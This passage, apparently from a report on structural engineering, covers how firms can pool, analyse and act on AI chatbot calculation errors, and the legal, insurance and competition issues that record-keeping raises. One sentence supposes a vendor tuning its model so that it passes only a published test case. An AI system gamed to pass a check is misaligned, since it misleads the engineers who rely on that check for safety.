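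Next, the analyst gives the task to the current version of the chatbot and to its main rivals, and checks their answers against a known right answer. For example, when bolts of diameter d pass through a thick packing plate of thickness t, the first-generation Eurocode multiplies the bolts' shear strength by 9d/(8d + 3t). With 20 mm bolts and a 20 mm plate, this factor is 180/220, or 0.82, so a chatbot that leaves it out overstates the strength by 22%. If the chatbot does this in one run out of five, 14 runs have a 96% chance of showing the fault at least once.

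Finally, the analyst ranks the faults by consequence. Three connections with overstated strength rank above 40 outdated references to a rule that hasn't changed. The ranking also depends on how many people use the tool and how late someone caught each error. The reports aren't precise enough to support a numerical score, so the analyst need only separate the faults that need a warning today from those that can wait for the next bulletin.

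### How pooling shortens the wait

One report may be a fluke, so suppose the analyst wants three cases before calling something a pattern. The average wait is three divided by the number of cases that reach the analyst each year. If a fault turns up 0.2 times a year in each firm, a firm on its own waits an average of 15 years. The table compares this with the wait for a group of 40 firms. The last column assumes that cases occur at random and independently.

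| Who reports | Cases received a year | Average wait for three cases | Chance of three within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, every case | 0.2 | 15 years | 0.1% |
| 40 firms, every case | 8 | 4.5 months | 99% |
| 40 firms, 10% of cases | 0.8 | 3.75 years | 5% |

At a 10% reporting rate, the 40 firms submit only as many reports as four firms that report everything. Raising the rate to 20% would add as many reports as recruiting another 40 firms, and would probably be cheaper.

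The last column matters because vendors replace their models often. If a model lasts a year, the group in the bottom row will usually find the pattern after the vendor has replaced the model. To have an even chance of collecting three cases within the year, the firms would need to report about a third of the cases they see.

The analyst can avoid most of this wait by rerunning the task as soon as the first report arrives. If the chatbot makes the same mistake in 5 of 14 runs, the analyst doesn't need to wait for two more firms to encounter it. At the 10% rate, the first report arrives after 15 months on average, and the chance of getting at least one within a year is 55%. Rerunning the task requires the full prompt, which is a strong reason to ask reporters for it. Waiting for three cases is still useful when the analyst can't reproduce the fault.

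The figures also assume that every firm is equally likely to encounter the fault. If only ten of the 40 firms design steel connections, the other 30 will not help find this fault.

### Estimating what the checks missed

In the example of 190 caught errors and 10 escapes, the number of escapes was given. A real firm has to estimate it, which it can do from the overlap between two checkers' lists, as with Anna and Ben, using a method called capture-recapture. Suppose the first reviewer of a batch finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18).

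The mathematician George Pólya proposed the formula for proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) explains the reasoning. If there are e errors in total, and the first reviewer finds a share p of them and the second a share q, they find about pe and qe errors. If they work independently, about pqe errors appear on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives e. The total here is about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, which leaves four errors that neither reviewer found.

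The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the reviewers shared 15 errors instead of 18, the total would be 48 and nine would remain unseen. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether two margin comments describe the same error. Klazar proves that the formula is very likely to come close when there are enough errors, but his guarantee is conservative and becomes useful only with thousands. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Few design offices can spare four, so a firm with two should treat its estimate as rough.

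Independence, the assumption most likely to fail, means that an error the first reviewer has missed is no harder than average for the second to find. If both reviewers rely on the same AI tool, and the batch contains another 20 errors that the tool never flags, the reviewers could still find 30 and 24 errors with 18 in common. The formula would still give 40, although the batch contains 60 errors, 24 of them unseen.

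Experiments suggest this is a real danger. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one of those reviews plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. Some of the gain may come from the second model being a better reviewer, because two reviews by that model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

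Using two products from the same company may not help much either. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text and found that two from the same developer missed many of the same pages. Even detectors from different sources shared some misses, which made the estimated amount of AI text too low.

Human reviewers can also become less independent if they use AI without disclosing it. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that scientists reviewing the same paper now make more of the same criticisms than they used to. The overlap grew even among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, and the researchers could not tell how much of that growth came from undetectable AI use. A firm that wants a reliable estimate should ask both reviewers which tools they used, and ideally have one of them work without AI.

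The second reviewer should also do the calculation before seeing the first answer. *VADE* (2026) describes a test with 133 defects in financial and legal analyses, all found by a second worker who worked out the answer from the evidence alone. An inspector who received both the finished analysis and the evidence missed 32% of them entirely. Most of the missed defects affected the main conclusion. The test left out any defects that the second worker missed, so it can't show whether the inspector would have caught some of those.

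A firm can also plant known errors to measure how many a checker catches. If it plants 20 in a batch of drawings and the checker finds 15, the catch rate is about 75%. If the checker also finds 36 real errors, that rate suggests there were 48 in total. This method also works for AI checkers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of them, and two smaller specialised tools found almost none. The result is fair only if the planted errors are as subtle as real ones. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the drawings leave the office.

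### Why counts mislead

Suppose a firm records 20 AI errors in the spring and 40 in the autumn. If its engineers did 1,000 AI-assisted calculations in the spring and 4,000 in the autumn, the error rate fell from 2% to 1%. The count could also have doubled because a training day reminded people to report.

New models cause a similar problem. Suppose engineers used the old version of a chatbot for 1,500 calculations and recorded 30 errors, then used its replacement for 200 calculations and recorded 10. The replacement has fewer recorded errors but a higher error rate, 5% compared with 2%. Anyone who combined the two versions would get 2.4% and miss the change.

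The most useful denominator for a near-miss rate is the number of AI-assisted calculations that went through a design check, broken down by tool, version and type of task. A firm can collect this count by adding a line to the calculation cover sheet, or from its verification records if it keeps them. The count should exclude unchecked work, because nobody has had a chance to catch errors in it.

The number of prompts is easier to get, since many vendors show it on an administrator's page. It is accurate enough to show that use has tripled, but an engineer who asks the same question in five different ways adds five to the count. The number of AI accounts is a poor substitute because many account holders rarely use the tools.

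A shared host should ask every firm each quarter for its denominator, such as the number of calculations it checked, even if the firm has no errors to report. "No errors in 300 checked calculations" is useful information, whereas a firm that sends nothing may have found no errors or may not have checked. The result doesn't show that the tool is safe, because a tool with a true error rate of 1% would produce no errors in 300 calculations about 5% of the time.

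### Sorting reports automatically

Software can help an analyst find earlier reports of the same event. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Their system turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the known incidents by how closely they resemble the new report.

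The new system put the right incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of 475 test reports, compared with 58.4% for an older method based on shared words. With only the titles, the new system's accuracy dropped to 77.2%, so a host should expect less accurate suggestions for a report as brief as "wrong bolt strength". In another test, the researchers added training data in date order, as it would arrive in a growing database. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, with a dip to 88.3% along the way.

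Engineering reports would probably be harder to match than news stories. Two news stories about the same accident usually name the same company and place, but a host removes those details from its reports. An engineering analyst also wants to connect different events with the same cause, and Russo and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording may not reveal a shared cause. The system ranks incidents already in its database, so a person still has to recognise a new kind of failure. The researchers had not yet tried the system with editors handling live reports.

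Language models can also suggest causes or group similar comments, but the choice of model affects the result. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, several models grouped the same reviewers' criticisms, and their estimates of overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which language models inferred possible causes from incident reports, but they consider AI incident analysis to be at an early stage. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

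A host could have software suggest three similar records for each new report and let an engineer decide which ones match. It should also have someone group a random sample by hand every few months. Otherwise, a language model that shares a blind spot with the chatbot might sort the packing-plate reports under "user error" without anyone noticing.

### What the host sends out

The analysis can lead to several kinds of action, and a serious fault usually needs all of them:

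| Output | Who receives it | Packing-plate example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Firms that use the tool | Search all connections designed with this version for packing thicker than a third of the bolt diameter |
| Test case | Whoever approves new versions | 20 mm bolts and a 20 mm plate; the right answer includes the factor 0.82 |
| Checklist change | Designers and checkers | Ask whether any bolts pass through packing |
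| Request to the vendor | The company that sells the tool | Correct the fault, give a date and tell other customers |

In each alert, the host should name the tool and version, give the wrong and right answers, and tell readers what to do about live projects. The host should also state how often the fault appeared, such as "5 of 14 runs on 3 June". Otherwise, a reader who tries the prompt once and gets the right answer may dismiss the warning.

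The test case will probably stay useful longest, because firms can rerun it whenever the vendor changes the model, even after the original alert is out of date. The host should keep a few versions with different dimensions unpublished, in case a vendor adjusts its tool to get only the published example right. Checklists lose their value more easily, because people stop reading long ones. A firm that adds a question about packing should look for an old one to remove.

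A host can also answer questions from its records. When a government agency needs information on an urgent safety issue, NASA usually answers within two to ten working days. An engineering firm about to buy a tool for connection design could ask what other firms have reported about it.

### Finding out whether a warning worked

The FAA had years of data on close encounters near Washington before the 2025 collision, so a host can't assume that people will act on what they know and has to ask whether they have. For the packing-plate alert, it could give each firm 30 days to say whether it has searched its live projects, how many affected connections it found, and what it changed.

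NASA's experience suggests that many recipients won't answer. Connell reports that ASRS sent 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 and received 887 responses. (She gives the response rate as 47.6%, but these figures give 42%.) In 21% of the responses, the recipient had acted because of the alert, which is about 186 cases, or 9% of all alerts. Another 12% of responses described action that had begun but not finished. The true effect may be larger, since some recipients could have fixed the problem without replying.

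In another 21% of responses, the recipient disputed the facts, and in 13% the recipient said the alert contained too little information to act on. An engineering host should be able to do better on both, because its analyst can often rerun a chatbot's calculation before sending the alert and can include the prompt so that the vendor can repeat the test.

Even a firm that has acted may not have solved the problem, so the host also needs to watch for further errors. The number of reports is misleading because it often rises after a good warning, when people know what to look for. Who catches the error is a better measure. Suppose that before the alert, checkers found nine of 12 missing reductions and authors found three. Afterwards there are 20 reports, but authors found 16 of them, so engineers now catch most of the errors before the design check. A random sample of finished calculations should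 then contain fewer connections with the reduction missing.

If the vendor replaced the model in the same month as the alert, the analyst should run the original prompt on the new version. If it gives the right answer, the improvement may have nothing to do with the alert. If the fault is still there and fewer errors reach the checkers, the alert probably helped.

The host should close the alert once the fault has gone, since old warnings make people less likely to read new ones. The number of clean runs needed to show that it has gone depends on how often the fault used to appear. For a fault that appeared in one run out of ten, 29 right answers in a row are reasonable evidence of a fix, because the old version would have produced them only about 5% of the time. The test case stays in use because a later version could bring the fault back.

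## Legal and insurance risks of keeping records

A firm that records its AI errors creates documents that a claimant might seek in a lawsuit. Quatman (2012), in *Missouri Enacts First "Peer Review" Privilege for Design Professionals*, reported that design firms were reluctant even to teach their own staff the lessons of finished projects, because aggressive lawyers might seek the course materials. Quatman was general counsel of an engineering firm and gave no figures, but the fear is partly justified. A court in the United States or the United Kingdom would probably let a claimant see an ordinary log of caught errors. Whether the log hurts the firm depends mostly on what the firm did after each entry.

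### Whether a claimant can demand the log

Suppose that in March a reviewer catches a chatbot's error in the bending moment for the floor beam, and the firm records it. In September the chatbot makes the same mistake in the design of a library, the checker misses it, and the finished floor sags and cracks. The council that owns the library sues, and its lawyer asks for every record the firm has of the chatbot's errors.

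US lawyers call this stage discovery. The federal rules let each side obtain material that is relevant to the dispute, proportionate to its size and not privileged, and most state rules are similar. The March record concerns another building, but it describes the same tool making the same mistake, so a judge would probably consider it relevant. In England and Wales, the equivalent is disclosure, and a party normally has to hand over documents that damage its own case as well as those that support it. In the courts that hear most large construction disputes, it must disclose the damaging documents it knows about even if nobody asks for them. Marking the log "confidential" does not exempt it in either country.

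Privilege is the main exception. It covers communications with a lawyer to get legal advice, and documents prepared for a current or expected lawsuit. A firm keeps an error log to improve its work, so the log fits neither category.

American companies have also argued for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect candid internal reviews from disclosure. The most useful case is *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that no such privilege protects routine safety reviews made before an accident. A ship's first mate had injured his back in a slip that he blamed on oil leaking from a mooring fitting. He asked for about a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee, and the company refused. A jury found for the company, but the appeals court ordered a new trial and told the company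 to produce the minutes.

The judges reasoned that companies would continue such reviews anyway, to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. That is plausible for a leaking fitting, which people can see and slip on, but less convincing for a wrong formula that an engineer has already deleted, since nobody outside the office will ever know about it. Quatman's account of design firms contradicts the judges' assumption, though neither Quatman nor the judges had data.

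The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to investigations after an accident, where it thought the risk of disclosure was more likely to discourage candour. Some trial courts have gone further. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes one that protected the analysis and recommendations in a report on an Amtrak accident. But in the later case of *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al*, which concerned a report written after an accident, the court noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has recognised the privilege at all. Most negligence claims against engineers also depend on state law, which varies, so a firm would be unwise to rely on the privilege.

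The result is much the same in English law. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railway employee who had died in a collision sought the railway's internal report on the collision. The railway had written the report both to prevent further accidents and to brief its solicitors. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation was not the dominant purpose. An error log has a weaker claim to privilege than that report, because nobody has been hurt or is preparing for a lawsuit.

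Even if a firm keeps no log, a court can order it to produce the chatbot's history, the marked-up calculation and the email to the technician. A log puts this evidence in order, which is a disadvantage for the firm, and adds to the cost of a dispute because somebody has to search it. In a survey of 15 insurers by the broker Ames & Gough, 93% said that defence costs were making claims more expensive, partly because of electronic discovery (Risk & Insurance's *A&E Professional Liability Market Faces Reckoning as Claim Severity Soars* (2026)).

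Deleting the log after a dispute has begun is far worse than handing it over. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant documents, and a court may assume that anything the firm destroyed was damaging.

### What the log would prove

The library's owner would use the March record to argue that the firm knew its chatbot confused fixed and simply supported beams but kept using it. According to the Ninth Circuit, such records can show whether a company knew of a hazard, whether it thought the hazard dangerous, whether it assigned someone to deal with it, and what that person did.

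The same questions can help the firm. Suppose the March record shows that the reviewer searched the other live projects that afternoon, a named engineer added the end supports to the office template within a week, and ten test runs gave the right answer. The firm still made a mistake on the library, but it can show that it took reasonable steps to prevent one. If the record instead stayed open for six months with the note "staff reminded", the owner has strong evidence that the firm was careless. A firm that doesn't intend to act on its log would reduce its legal risk by not keeping one, but this wouldn't make its buildings any safer.

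A log adds little to a claim that the firm knew AI was generally unreliable. Negligence covers what a competent engineer ought to have known as well as what the firm did know, and the Institution of Structural Engineers has publicly warned that language models invent equations. An error rate is also less damaging than it looks. If a log shows 12 errors in 300 checked outputs, the owner's lawyer will say that the firm knew 4% of the answers were wrong. The firm can reply that this is why it checks every output, but that reply fails if nobody checked the library.

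Lawyers and insurers interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute also said that an inaccurate AI output becomes a legal problem only if it influences an engineering decision without appropriate review. A couple of participants expected disputes to depend increasingly on how a firm reviewed and documented its AI-assisted decisions. A future claimant may also ask why the firm did not use an AI tool to check the work.

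The Legal 500 notes that a missing verification record doesn't prove that nobody did the check. But without a record the firm has to rely on memory, which is a poor defence in construction because a claim may arrive ten years after the checker has retired. The article also warns that following a written method doesn't guarantee protection from liability. A record is evidence of care only if it is accurate, and a form on which someone ticked "verified" 300 times in one afternoon would count against the firm.

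American evidence law also protects the firm if it changes its template after the library floor cracks. The owner generally can't use that change to prove negligence, because courts don't want to discourage repairs. The rule doesn't cover the March change, which came before the damage, but the firm would want the court to see that earlier change.

### Whether a record creates a duty to warn

Any duty to warn comes from what the engineer knows, so an engineer who notices a dangerous fault has the same duty whether or not they record it. A written record does make that knowledge easier to prove.

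The client for the first beam never received the wrong number, so the firm has nothing to warn that client about. It may, however, have to recheck other current projects. English courts have held that a designer may have to revisit a design before construction finishes if something happens that would prompt a competent designer to do so, and finding the same error in a shared template would probably qualify. The law on finished buildings is less settled, but a firm that knew a particular floor was dangerous and stayed silent would struggle to defend itself before a court or a licensing board.

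Engineers generally have no legal duty to warn other firms' clients about a fault in a chatbot, but professional codes set a higher standard. Under the British *Statement of Ethical Principles*, from the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering, engineers should put the health and safety of others first and draw attention to hazards. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, also puts public safety first, but it forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent unless the law or the code itself authorises or requires it. An engineer can usually satisfy both the safety and confidentiality rules by reporting the tool, the prompt and the wrong formula without any details that could identify the client.

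In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered a fictional case close to a caught AI error. An environmental engineer uses an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure and reviews them only briefly. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require. The board concluded that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but sealing the plans without properly supervising the work was. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract requires it, though it favours openness when AI plays a substantial part.

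The board also criticised the engineer for entering the client's information into a public AI tool without permission, and compared this to publishing the information. Nobody asked the board whether the engineer should warn earlier clients or other users of the tool. If the tool left out safety features once, it is sensible to recheck any earlier plans it drafted. The board's opinions are not legal advice, as NSPE points out, and a contract may be stricter. According to the ACEC Research Institute, some public owners now include contract clauses on AI disclosure and confidentiality, so a firm should read its contract before sending a prompt to anyone outside the firm.

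### When to tell the insurer

Engineers buy professional liability insurance, called professional indemnity insurance in Britain, to cover claims about their mistakes. It is normally "claims-made", which means the policy in force when the claim arrives is the one that pays, whatever the date of the mistake. If a firm finds a serious error in 2026 and the claim arrives in 2028, the 2028 insurer may refuse to cover it because the firm already knew about the problem. The solution is to send the 2026 insurer a notice of circumstances, a warning that a claim may follow.

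ACEC (2026) published the answers of 16 American insurers and underwriting agencies to a 2025 survey. All 16 accept notice of a circumstance that could lead to a claim, and all assign a later claim to the policy in force when the firm gave notice. Only three require notice, and the others leave it to the firm. However, one of those others warned that it might question cover for a later claim if the firm had known of the circumstance and not reported it.

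A typical wording in the survey covers any circumstance that "may reasonably be expected to give rise to a Claim", and most of the insurers define a claim as a demand for money or services. An error that the checker corrects before anyone outside the firm sees it doesn't meet that test, because nobody has lost anything. The position changes as the error gets closer to the building:

| What happened | What the firm should do |
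|---|---|
| The checker corrects the beam before the drawings leave the office | Record it in the log |
| The fabricator queries the beam before cutting any steel | Record it; ask the broker if the delay could cost someone money |
| The fabricator has already cut the steel | Give notice, because the contractor may claim the cost |
| A search finds the same error in a finished floor | Deal with the danger and give notice the same day |

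Policy wordings differ, so the table is only a starting point. British policies often require firms to notify the insurer of circumstances that could lead to a claim. Whether a firm must report a particular circumstance can depend on whether the policy says "may" or "likely to" lead to a claim. English courts have taken "likely" to mean at least an even chance. Whatever the wording, a vague notice that "our chatbot sometimes makes mistakes" may not protect the firm, because insurers usually want to know the specific error, the project and the possible loss.

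Firms may worry that giving notice will raise their premiums, and claims history ranks high among the factors that insurers in the ACEC survey use to set prices. The survey doesn't cover how they treat notices that never lead to a claim. Early notice also gets firms help with possible claims. Travelers, for example, pays to investigate them without charging the firm's deductible or using up its cover.

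When a British firm renews its insurance, it has a separate duty under the Insurance Act 2015 to tell the insurer about every material circumstance that its senior managers know or ought to know, after a reasonable search. One corrected formula is hardly material, but fourteen connections with overstated strength, three of which reached site, might well be. If the firm leaves them out, the insurer may be able to reduce a later payment or, in serious cases, refuse to pay. The lack of a log is not a defence if a reasonable search would have found the errors.

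### AI exclusions and underwriting questions

NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports that most underwriters did not yet consider AI when deciding whether to offer cover, but were starting to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work. The insurers recommended written rules on AI use, supervision, approval and documentation. By February 2026, 80% of the 15 insurers in the Ames & Gough survey saw AI and other technology as a major disruption to their market. The same share named structural engineering as a leading source of expensive claims, so structural firms should expect particularly close questions.

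Some insurers have gone further and excluded AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings, released exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These forms are for general liability policies, which mainly cover accidents such as a visitor tripping in the office and usually exclude design errors already. News Channel Nebraska's *Insurance Carriers Add AI Exclusions to Design Professional E&O Policies* (2026), a press release, presents them as a threat to engineers' professional cover, but the connection is weaker than it suggests. The release also names Berkley, AIG and Great American as seeking approval for AI exclusions.

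The insurers Berkley, Hamilton and Philadelphia have excluded AI from certain professional liability products, according to Risk Specialty Group (2026), a broker that sells advice on such exclusions. Its announcement doesn't establish how many engineers have policies with these exclusions. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover through a changed definition or an application question, so searching a policy for the word "exclusion" is not enough.

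If a policy excludes losses arising from AI, a record stating that a chatbot miscalculated a moment could help the insurer argue that it need not pay. The chatbot's history would prove the same thing, so having the exclusion removed or narrowed before renewal is better than not keeping the record. WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, another press release, claims that insurers often offer broader wording to firms with documented checks and sign-off by a licensed engineer. The claim is self-interested but believable, since most insurers in the ACEC survey already offer credits for peer reviews and risk management programmes. A firm that tells an underwriter "we checked 300 AI-assisted calculations and found 12 errors" is also more convincing than one that claims never to have seen any.

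### Ways to protect honest records

**Separating facts from opinions of fault.** Recording what happened and why, without saying who was at fault, is the only protection a firm can adopt immediately and on its own. The next engineer can use a cause such as "The prompt did not say that the ends could rotate", whereas "The author was negligent" is a legal conclusion that the reviewer isn't qualified to reach and that nobody can learn from. Leaving out such opinions hides no facts, so claimants have little to object to. Some American courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis but have generally left the facts open to claimants, so in those courts an analysis kept separate from the facts may also be easier to protect.

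The firm should keep "the beam would have had a third less strength than it needed", even if a cautious lawyer would prefer "moment corrected". The shortfall is a calculated fact, and readers need it to see the danger.

**Reporting through a lawyer.** Both countries already protect genuine requests for legal advice. If a firm finds an undersized beam in an occupied building, it should call its lawyer early and let the lawyer direct the investigation into who is liable. Sending the routine log through the lawyer is unlikely to protect it, because courts look at why a document exists. English law is especially strict. A graduate's report to the firm's solicitor may fall outside the privilege if the graduate isn't authorised to seek the advice. Claimants would challenge the arrangement, and even if the courts upheld it, the firm could lose the protection by circulating the report widely enough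 for anyone to learn from it.

**Statutory privilege** covers American hospitals' reports to patient safety organizations, and Missouri has a narrow privilege for engineers, architects and surveyors. Missouri's legislature passed a first version in 2011, but the governor vetoed it as too broad. A narrower version became law in 2012. Quatman thought Missouri might be the first state with such a law.

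*Section 537.033* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2023) protects "lessons learned", meaning internal teaching and discussion among the designer's colleagues after a project is substantially complete. Courts can't admit the minutes as evidence, and nobody can make the participants reveal what they said. Documents available elsewhere remain available, and the state licensing board can still demand information.

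The law would do little to protect a near-miss database. The record of the floor beam dates from the design stage, and the statute expressly excludes in-house review comments from protection. If the firm discusses the same beam in a seminar after the building is finished, the seminar is protected, but the original record still isn't. A talk or report to outsiders, such as CROSS, does not count as lessons learned either. Under the statute, however, disclosing the minutes of a protected session, even to other designers, does not end their protection. A firm might therefore hold the session first and then send the minutes to a shared host, but it would be relying on an untested reading of the law.

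A better statute would cover near-miss reports that a firm sends to an approved host at any stage of a project. Claimants would rightly object that they lose the best evidence that a firm knew about a fault and ignored it. The Ninth Circuit made the same objection about manufacturers that conceal dangers. The law could reduce the harm by leaving the calculations, drawings and chatbot history open to claimants, and by letting a judge release a report if the firm took no action on it. English law has a similar rule for hospitals, under which the national body that investigates patient safety must keep certain material confidential unless the High Court orders its release. British engineers have no equivalent. There seems to be no published evidence on whether Missouri's firms discuss their mistakes more freely than firms in other states, which would be worth finding out before anyone copies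 the law.

Licensing boards could offer limited immunity by promising not to suspend or fine an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake that hurt nobody, as the FAA does for pilots. Claimants would lose nothing, because the promise would not affect lawsuits. The boards themselves would be likely to object, as would members of the public who see the promise as leniency. No American engineering board is known to offer such a waiver, and Missouri's statute leaves its board's powers intact. The nearest British example is the Building Safety Regulator's promise not to take enforcement action because of a voluntary report to CROSS. The benefit would probably be small, since boards rarely hear about a mistake that a checker corrected.

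## Getting competing firms to share

Even an engineering firm that doesn't fear lawsuits has a commercial reason to keep its AI errors private. A report mostly helps other firms, including some that bid for the same work, while the burden of reporting falls on the firm that wrote it.

### Why silence pays

Suppose ten firms could pool their reports. In this invented example, each firm's reports save each of the other nine £2,000 a year in avoided mistakes. Sharing costs a firm £6,000 a year: £2,000 in staff time, £3,000 for the risk that a client hears about its errors, and £1,000 for lost advantage over rivals. A firm that knows where a chatbot goes wrong can use it faster than rivals who don't, and it loses that advantage by sharing. The table shows what one firm gains or loses in a year.

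| This firm | The other nine share | The other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Gains £12,000 | Loses £6,000 |
| Stays silent | Gains £18,000 | £0 |

If the others share, the firm gets £18,000 worth of warnings whether or not it contributes, so staying silent saves it £6,000. If the others stay silent, sharing only costs it money. Staying silent is the better choice either way, but if all ten firms do so, each gets nothing instead of a net £12,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

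Real engineers are less calculating, and some send reports to CROSS even though they gain nothing by it. But a scheme that needs hundreds of reports a year can't rely on goodwill alone.

One remedy is to let only contributors read the full reports, as the chemical companies' database does. Sharing then pays once four other firms take part, because their reports are worth £8,000. But nobody wants to join first, so the host should sign up at least five firms before the database opens. A firm with no errors to report should qualify by sending in the number of calculations it checked, or the rule will shut out small practices.

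Firms also share more readily when they expect to deal with each other for years. A firm that stops reporting gains £6,000 in the first year, but if the host then excludes it, it loses £12,000 in every later year. The host can also make reporting worthwhile in itself, for example by retesting each fault on current tools and sending the results to the reporter first. If those results are worth more than £6,000 to the firm, it will share whatever the others do.

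Firms also have some interest in preventing each other's failures. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that without good safety statistics people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Suppose clients would ban AI-assisted design after a collapse, and the ban would cost each firm £200,000. If one firm's reports reduce the chance of this by one percentage point, they are worth £2,000 to that firm, which is only a third of what reporting costs it.

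### Clients' opinions and clients' secrets

A client choosing between two bidders may prefer the one with no known AI errors, even if that firm never looks for any, so a host should never publish error counts by firm. It can publish a list of members instead, so that clients can ask bidders whether they take part in a scheme rather than how many mistakes they have made. The list does narrow down who could have written a report, especially if it has only a few names. Professional bodies can also make taking part seem normal. According to Livesey, some already include awareness of CROSS in their requirements for continuing training.

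Engineering contracts commonly forbid the engineer to disclose a client's information without consent, unless it is already public or the law requires disclosure. The second exception doesn't cover voluntary reports. But standard formulas such as wL²/12 don't belong to any client, and an engineer can describe most AI errors with a span, a load and the name of a tool. For other errors, a firm can add a line to its standard terms that lets it send safety lessons to a named scheme if nobody could identify the client, project or site. Asking for this is much easier at the start of a job than after an error, when the client would learn from the request that something went wrong. Defence clients and some others will refuse, and the firm has to keep records from their projects to itself.

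### Prompts and vendors' terms

In the United States and the United Kingdom, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A library of tested prompts might qualify, but a one-line question about a beam would not. A firm that sent a secret prompt to rivals without conditions would lose the protection. The database host should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement, receive the full prompt, and publish a shorter one that produces the same error.

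A firm's three-page prompt might include its own method for laying out floors. If two lines about bolts are enough to trigger the fault, other firms need only those two lines. If the fault disappears without the rest of the prompt, the firm's own instructions are probably part of the cause, and the report is less useful to other firms.

Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Courts don't always uphold such clauses. In 2003 a New York judge barred the company behind McAfee antivirus software from using one, partly because its wording misled customers. AI vendors' terms vary and change often, so someone has to read them before the host names a tool. A ban on publishing test results arguably doesn't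 cover a single wrong answer, but it probably covers ten controlled runs on each of three rival products.

The host can't avoid a vendor's restrictions on publishing faults by buying its own licence, because it would have to accept the same terms. It is better to ask the vendor for written permission to publish safety faults, and to offer it 30 days' notice and space for a reply in return. Firms have the most influence over a vendor before they sign a contract. A professional body could draft a clause for them, but it should leave each firm free to decide whether to use it, because imposing contract terms on competing firms can cause problems under competition law.

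### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit output, and exchanging information can be illegal if it helps them do so. Using an independent host doesn't remove the risk. In a current American case, the plaintiffs allege that turkey producers exchanged confidential price data through a benchmarking service, Agri Stats, and used it to cut supply and raise prices. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice filed a statement in the case in March 2026 but didn't take a position on who should win.

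A wrong bending moment is much less commercially sensitive than a price. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gives sharing information to compare best practice as an example of collaboration, and says competition law often allows collaborations, depending on the circumstances (*Collaborating with other businesses*). In the United States, the closest model is a 2014 statement by the antitrust agencies, which said properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests applying the same approach to AI. An error report that gives the tool, version, fault and fix contains much the same kind of information as a report of a cyber threat.

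American firms can't count on an official exemption from antitrust law. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began seeking public input on new ones in February 2026 (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*). Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that eleven states and the District of Columbia have since opposed exceptions for particular industries. But engineers probably don't need an exemption, because firms can pool error reports without agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors whether AI companies may make agreements of that kind, which is the subject of the wider debate about exemptions for AI safety.

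The denominator, the count of AI-assisted calculations each firm checked, is the riskiest number in an error database. A rival who sees last quarter's count can estimate how busy the firm is and bid accordingly. Only the host should see each firm's number, and it should publish combined totals a few months late. Recent settlements with Agri Stats and RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, also include requirements on combining and ageing data, according to Mondaq's *Ryan Danks, John O'Toole And Nancy Stephen Examine Antitrust Risks* (2026). An older American rule for healthcare surveys accepted figures that were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total. US agencies withdrew that rule in 2023, so following it doesn't guarantee compliance with antitrust law, but it is still a sensible minimum.

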